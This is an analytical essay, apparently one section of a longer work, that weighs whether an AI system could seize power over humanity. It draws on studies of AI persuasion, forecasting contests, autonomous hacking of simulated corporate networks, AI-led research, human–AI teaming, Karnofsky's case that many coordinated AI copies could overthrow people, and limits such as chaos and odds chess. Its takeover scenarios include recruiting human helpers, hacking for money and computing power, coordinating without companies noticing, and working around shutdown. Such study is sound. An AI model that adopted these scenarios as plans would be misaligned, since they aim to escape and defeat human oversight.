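Of the abilities on Bostrom's list, AI has faced the best-prepared human opponents in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for positions on British policy in typed conversations with members of the public. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The members of the public rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the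 effect of a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours each on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

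The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 normally and 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This advantage falls some way short of the uncanny insight into human psychology suggested by the phrase "social manipulation superpower", but a system acting in the world would have no reason to keep to human speed and length.

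In a separate experiment, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller decision than handing over a power station. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody argued the other side. A minister under pressure from an AI system would have advisers, rivals and good reasons for suspicion. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

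It matters less that the effects of persuasion fade if a system needs somebody to act today. A system looking for helpers also wouldn't have to change the average opinion. If it could reach a million people at once, it could work with the few who agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks and other barriers on communication platforms to limit that reach. Their experiments did not test whether AI can persuade anyone to take a serious risk or break the law, which an illegal seizure of power would require.

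### Forecasting

Good strategy also depends on predicting events. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Typical questions concerned the price of oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

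The people who enter the cup may not be the best forecasters. Metaculus, the prediction platform that runs it, made a stricter comparison earlier in the year, when ten professionals and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, too small a margin to rule out chance. They had won the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, by 20 points. Pooling the forecasts helped the bots, since nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

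*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the cup placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. The writer still thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. As with persuasion, AI gains a lot from processing more material than a person can.

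A contest of this kind tests predictions of what will happen, but a strategist needs to predict what will happen if she acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls answers to questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" conditional forecasts. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best human forecasters.

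Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Suppose a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues for another year. A forecaster could rightly predict a weak economy if the Democrats win, although their victory would not have caused it. A strategist needs to know what the victory itself would cause, and nobody can replay a real year to find out. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

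Other parts of strategic prediction remain untested. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead, while a plan to gain power might take years. The Cup's questions also mostly concern events that do not respond to the forecaster, such as changes in the price of oil, whereas an enemy general may change his plans to prove a forecast wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also observes that leading forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress every year. That is a serious weakness in anyone planning to use AI to gain power or to stop someone else from doing so.

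Forecasting can already make money, which can buy some of what a system lacks. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio of bets that its AI chose on the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to what forecasting can earn, because a few people in any large group of gamblers will get very lucky.

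### Hacking

Hacking is the AI ability that has improved fastest in tests by outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures whether an AI system can take control of them without human help. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

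That network was weakly defended, and AISI noted that the model could not complete a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. A month later, Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

AISI then built a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for a single fast run, and adds that AISI took five months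 to design, build and secure the range.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small and used no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

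Controlling a computer network also falls short of controlling the organisation that owns it. A company under attack can disconnect its machines, restore its files from backups and call the police. Network owners can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. AISI's ranges had no such defender, so tests on them cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the models. For a system seeking power, hacking would be most useful for getting the resources that the other superpowers need, especially money, secrets and computing power.

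### AI research

Bostrom gives the most weight to skill at AI research, and much of the evidence about it comes from companies that would profit from it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Despite the reported increase, the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

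The two findings are consistent. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. The calculation is rough, because a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time, but it shows how automation can spread quickly through a company before progress speeds up much. The share of work that Claude leads is also rising so fast that the pace not having doubled yet is weak evidence about the next few years.

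Anthropic's figures come from real work rather than a simulation, so they measure the ability Bostrom has in mind more directly than the tests of persuasion, forecasting and hacking measure the corresponding abilities. But they do not show that the same systems could choose a research programme for themselves. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, were good at engineering but poor at judging which ideas to pursue.

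An AI that could improve AI would not necessarily gain every other superpower. Developers make the fastest progress on abilities they can score quickly. A hacking attempt succeeds or fails within hours, and a study participant's opinion shifts within 15 minutes, but a five-year plan to gain control of an industry takes five years to score. Strategy might therefore improve more slowly than other abilities, even in a system that was superb at AI research, unless skill at short tasks carries over to long ones or simulations can replace real-world tests.

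### Whether people with AI tools can keep up

People facing a hostile system would have computers to help them, and chess is the oldest test of whether people and computers do better together. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier when they played without computers. The computers had cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

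In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than skill at chess, and many people took the result as a sign that human–computer teams would remain the strongest players. They did for some years. But as chess programs improved, their human partners had less and less to add, and a grandmaster who overrules a modern program is usually making a mistake.

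Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much scores normally vary), but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that this second result depended on which partner was stronger. Compared with the stronger partner alone, the combination did 0.46 better when that partner was the person and 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

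The experiments in that study mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner, person or AI, did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would score below about 64% of the better partner's solo results.

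The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which suggests bad organisation causes some of the losses. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways.

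These results count against the hope that human judgement will always improve decisions. They also strengthen the pressure towards gradual disempowerment, because requiring a manager to approve an AI system's decisions may make them worse as well as slower.

In a conflict with a hostile AI system, a government would not need its officials to improve on the work of its own AI. It could set the objective and let the AI pursue it, which these experiments would count as AI working alone. People could therefore keep up even after their own skills had stopped helping, as long as they had AI systems that were as capable as the hostile one and obeyed them. They would need to know that these systems were loyal, and the studies provide no evidence that people can tell.

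### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks all these comparisons may set too high a standard. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he accepts that a superintelligence could overpower humanity but argues that systems no more capable than people might also do it if there were enough of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do so.

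Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and his numbers depend on this difference. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first system able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so there might be billions of them.

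At current prices, the population would probably be much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI range cost about $11 an hour, so a copy working around the clock would cost about $95,000 a year. A hundred thousand copies would cost nearly $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Three hundred million would cost about $29 trillion, close to the annual output of the US economy. The developer's own costs may be well below the price it charges, and prices have fallen quickly before, but the cost of running a system that reasons for hours at a time still limits Karnofsky's scenario.

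The assumption that the copies would cooperate is more important. A large group has little power if its members cannot act together. Peasants outnumbered landlords for most of recorded history, and most of their revolts failed. Karnofsky himself compares the AI systems to a discontented population that mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to unite. If a hundred companies each ran a million copies on different tasks, the copies would need a way to agree on a plan without the companies noticing, and a reason to pursue it instead of their assigned work.

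Like Kokotajlo, Karnofsky thinks rivalry between AI systems would not protect people if the systems joined forces. He concedes that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the computers, but he expects a large enough population of AI systems to find a way around this. His argument therefore depends on enormous numbers and close cooperation rather than superhuman ability, and cooperation on that scale is itself a strategic skill.

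Adding copies of a model also fills fewer gaps in ability than adding people would, because the copies share the same blind spots. If a thousand copies of the original KataGo each played a game against an opponent who knew its flaw, almost all of them would lose.

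## What intelligence cannot do

A system could beat people at every cognitive task and still fail to dominate them, because success does not always depend on thinking. Even the cleverest gambler will lose money at roulette if she plays long enough. Critics of the argument for human obsolescence say much of life is at least partly like this. Some events are too unpredictable to plan around, and many projects have to wait for materials, experiments or other people's agreement.

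The usual reply is that a system only has to outdo its opponents, who face the same limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). But a limit that applies to both sides can still change the result. A genius has no advantage over a fool at roulette, and a siege that neither side can hurry favours whoever has more food.

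### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that even an unlimited intelligence could predict some things only slightly better than people can. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

T = d × log<sub>2</sub>(E/e)

days, where *e* is the error in the first measurement and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose she measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees, and errors double every two days. The error can double five times before it is too large, so her forecasts are useful for 10 days. Instruments a thousand times better would add only about 20 days, and making them a thousand times better again would add another 20.

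This overstates how well forecasters can predict the weather, because errors about small things such as gusts grow much faster than errors about large things such as storms. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do after about 10 days.

Pinball is a simpler example. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error that began the size of an atom is as large as a bumper. A player who launched the ball a thousand times more precisely could predict about four more bounces.

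People may be partly chaotic too. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) addresses a particular kind of scenario, in which an AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in his next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the system's victory. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, but it doesn't rule out simpler forms of manipulation, such as offering the operator a million pounds.

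The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. The main reason, given by a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Good pinball players try to keep the ball away from the bumpers, and a government can secure a reliable water supply by building reservoirs, without knowing when it will rain. Averages are also often predictable when individual events are not. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

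The reply therefore answers the argument from chaos, except that luck helps the weaker side, especially in a single contest. A professional poker player loses many hands to beginners but makes money over thousands of hands. Similarly, an AI system would get the full benefit of its skill if it could improve its position through many small gambles, but much less if it had to risk everything on a single attempt to seize power.

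### Hard computations and drawn games

Some problems are hard even when nothing about them is uncertain. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, which takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could handle 60 choices in about a second, but 100 choices would take it about 40,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

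Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route for a delivery van, have no solution method that is always fast. But delivery companies manage well with slightly longer routes, and a company can beat its competitors by finding better routes than theirs, even if those aren't the shortest possible.

Intelligence is not enough when an approximate answer is useless, as in code-breaking. A modern encryption key can have 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, and a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt the message. Trying every value at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. To read the message, a superintelligence would have to find a weakness in the mathematics, or steal the key or exploit a mistake in the surrounding software, as human hackers do.

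Heninger and Johnson also mention tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful ten-year-old. Most mathematicians suspect that chess is also a draw with perfect play, yet people lose to chess programs because the game is too complicated for them to play perfectly. Wars and elections are more like chess. Nuclear deterrence may be the closest thing to noughts and crosses in world politics, since a country that only wants to avoid invasion can settle for a draw as long as its missile submarines stay hidden.

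### Short-term and long-term tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the idea of chaos to companies and countries. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but argue that its advantage will shrink as plans get longer. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but for a day next year neither can do much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect something similar in business, with an AI engineer improving much more on a human engineer than an AI chief executive would on a human one.

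Barak and Edelman define a short-term task as one whose result people can judge when it is finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. A long-term task might be increasing a company's value over the next decade. They imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If long-term planning brings little extra advantage, the all-AI firm has no overwhelming lead. For the same reason, they say that anyone assessing the danger of a hostile AI system with long-term goals should compare it with people helped by short-term AI.

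They also cite Swedish conscription tests, in which doctors outscored both politicians and chief executives, but this evidence again covers only the narrow range of human ability.

Barak and Edelman also argue that developers will train powerful systems mostly on short-term tasks, and that such systems will not automatically acquire long-term goals. Suppose a developer rewards a system only for completing a whole plan, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system would complete about 37% of 100-step plans but only one in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps, so it would learn almost nothing from the longer ones.

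Their essay dates from the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) worked well mainly in games. Developers now use it routinely to train language models, and the longest software tasks that models can complete have gone from ones that take a person minutes to ones that take many hours. This weakens the training argument, though a task of many hours is still much shorter than a ten-year plan.

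Readers of the essay also questioned its division of jobs. One pointed out that mathematicians can work on a programme for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while many politicians think no further than the next election. Another objected that a hostile system would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, whereas the essay would have to rule out every such strategy.

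A more basic problem is that long-term success does not require accurate long-term predictions. If a firm's weekly decisions made it grow 1% faster than its rivals every week, after ten years it would have grown about 177 times as much as they had, without ever planning more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that the rivals would buy the same AI and make equally good decisions. That may be true of ordinary firms, but in a conflict with a hostile system, people could match its decisions only if they had AI that was about as capable and worked for them.

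Barak and Edelman suggest that people might be able to judge a machine's ideas, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. A machine might similarly explain an idea to people who could never have thought of it. Checking works best for proofs and computer programs. It would help less with a strategy whose value nobody could judge for ten years, and Barak and Edelman think a company's directors would be unwise to accept such a strategy on trust.

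### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the benefit of adding one more unit of something its marginal return. An air force that already has more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes applying this idea to intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would still limit it.

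Besides chaos, he lists four limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Laws, habits and governments can block an invention that works. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

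Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and AI systems to find ways around many of them. For example, they might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on animals, or help build a better particle accelerator. He thinks enough talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at at least ten times the present rate.

Amodei's best example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. For much of that time, they apparently lacked the idea. However, Amodei picked this case with hindsight, and a list of discoveries that had to wait for better instruments would suggest the opposite. He also has a financial interest in the argument because he runs a company that sells AI.

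The same limits affect any attempt to gain power. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, accounted for about 4% of the cost of the American bomb project. Most of the money went on enormous plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Better physicists at Los Alamos could not have saved much of that money, although a cheaper way to enrich uranium would have.

Construction delays would slow both people and a hostile AI system, but they favour people, who already have factories, power stations and armies. The system would therefore do better to buy, hack or talk its way into existing facilities than to build its own, and its success would depend on how well people guarded them.

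The need for consent is a different sort of limit because it depends partly on the AI system's values. Amodei says that a system with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done. A hostile system might not care about either, so the rules on clinical trials would slow down a hospital's AI but not one that wanted to release a disease. The hostile system would still need people's cooperation for as long as they ran the power stations.

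These limits give workers little protection from gradual replacement. A laboratory culture that takes three days to grow takes just as long for a human biologist, so her employer only has to decide whether she or a machine does the rest of the work better for the money.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humans gained this power through technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI, since using tools is part of what makes human intelligence special. On this view, AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world without taking control of it.

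A diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts two accounts of how people might lose control of AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that people who fear superintelligence expect greater capability to lead almost inevitably to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as separate steps. In their account, institutions, incentives and regulations affect how much power people give a capable system, so safety measures belong there. For example, a bank could use a brilliant AI system to look for fraud without letting it move money.

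This is a good objection to treating premise 2, that ability brings power, as obvious. It is less reassuring about what people will choose to do, since competition might push the bank to let its AI system move money. The comparison with people who use AI also means less once they contribute nothing themselves, like a grandmaster who copies every move from a chess program.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about AI. They said it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

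The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May, although an AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI has already overtaken the best people. Part of its evidence is traders' reports of their own profits, including one claim of beating the stock market by 25%. Successful traders are more likely to boast than unsuccessful ones, so this is weaker evidence than a contest in which everyone answers the same questions.

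AI may soon be slightly better at forecasting than any human, but it is unclear how much further it could improve. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* expects normal-sized improvements rather than miracles. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become vastly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting. It compares this to predicting that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck. If the comparison is right, a low ceiling on forecasting is not evidence of a low ceiling on engineering or hacking.

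The persuasion prediction has done worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate, though the donations came out of a £1 bonus, so giving was only slightly against anyone's self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes the two predictions as falsified or soon to be. That judgment is premature for forecasting and for persuading people to make large sacrifices, but people were further from the limits of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

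*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the core of the normal-technology thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. A failed prediction about persuasion would not refute that account. But an extremely persuasive system would be harder to keep away from power, because it could persuade the people in charge to give it some.

### What odds chess measures

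If power depends on resources as well as intelligence, it would help to know how far one can make up for a lack of the other. Chess offers a rough measure, because the stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one or more pieces.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, by the blogger titotal, responds to the claim that humanity could no more beat a superintelligence than an amateur could beat a grandmaster. Titotal, who estimated his rating at about 1100, played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided obvious mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could, until his extra queen decided the game. He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any amount of intelligence.

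A program can do better than that experiment suggests, because Stockfish plays as though its opponent will always find the best reply. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to give odds to people. These versions learn from models of human play and steer towards positions where people make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which 17 players received rook odds at classical speed (90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move). Most of the other results in the table below come from blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, or bullet, which is even faster.

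| Human player | Program starts without | Speed | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal (about 1100), against Stockfish | Queen | Casual | Won 1 of 10 |
| titotal, against Stockfish | Two bishops | Casual | About even |
| titotal, against Stockfish | Rook | Casual | Lost about 1 in 50 |
| 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
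| Hikaru Nakamura, an elite grandmaster | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
| Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | Queen, with Xiong giving up a knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

The Nakamura results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds-playing programs on his home computers. His *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the contest Xiong won, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed, and Xiong had a losing score on his first day.

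People do much better against a strong chess program when they have more time to think. Kaufman calculates that the program, starting without a rook, performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 at classical speed. He estimates that at classical speed it would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. The program usually moves quickly at either speed, so the difference comes from how long the person can think. If real conflicts are similar, people would keep more of their advantage in resources by slowing events down.

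Having more pieces is not enough to win if a person plays carelessly. In Jerusalem, nobody with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97% beat the program at rook odds, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Titled players can spot most of the traps if they have time, but the program sets so many that they eventually miss one.

Online results probably make the program look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly move on to harder odds, while those who keep losing stay at the same odds. People also tend to copy the program's fast pace, which makes them play worse. The Jerusalem match largely avoids these problems, because the players used real boards and competed for prize money.

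A commenter on the same post noticed that the program is much more dangerous when it has many pieces left, because it has more possible moves in which to find a trick. Exchanging pieces removes those options. People facing a hostile AI system could similarly try to limit its options by disconnecting computers and freezing bank accounts, if they recognised the danger in time.

Odds chess differs from a real conflict in several ways. Chess players take turns, see the whole board, and cannot invent new pieces or persuade their opponent's pieces to change sides. As titotal acknowledges, secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. One reader added that a superintelligence would not let people find out there was a fight until it had already won. Other differences favour people. A government that discovered a hostile system early might be able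 to bomb the building that houses it, which no chess player can do to an opponent. The resources on each side could also be far more unequal than in any game of odds chess.

Nobody knows how large an advantage in resources superior intelligence can overcome outside chess, or whether humanity's advantage would be worth a knight or ten queens. The history of odds chess gives reason to distrust confident guesses in either direction. Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that he doubted anyone two years earlier had imagined a program that could play without a rook and still beat grandmasters by wide margins. But Xiong still won his match, after losing many games while he learned how the program played, and a government facing a superintelligence might not get the chance to learn from a loss.
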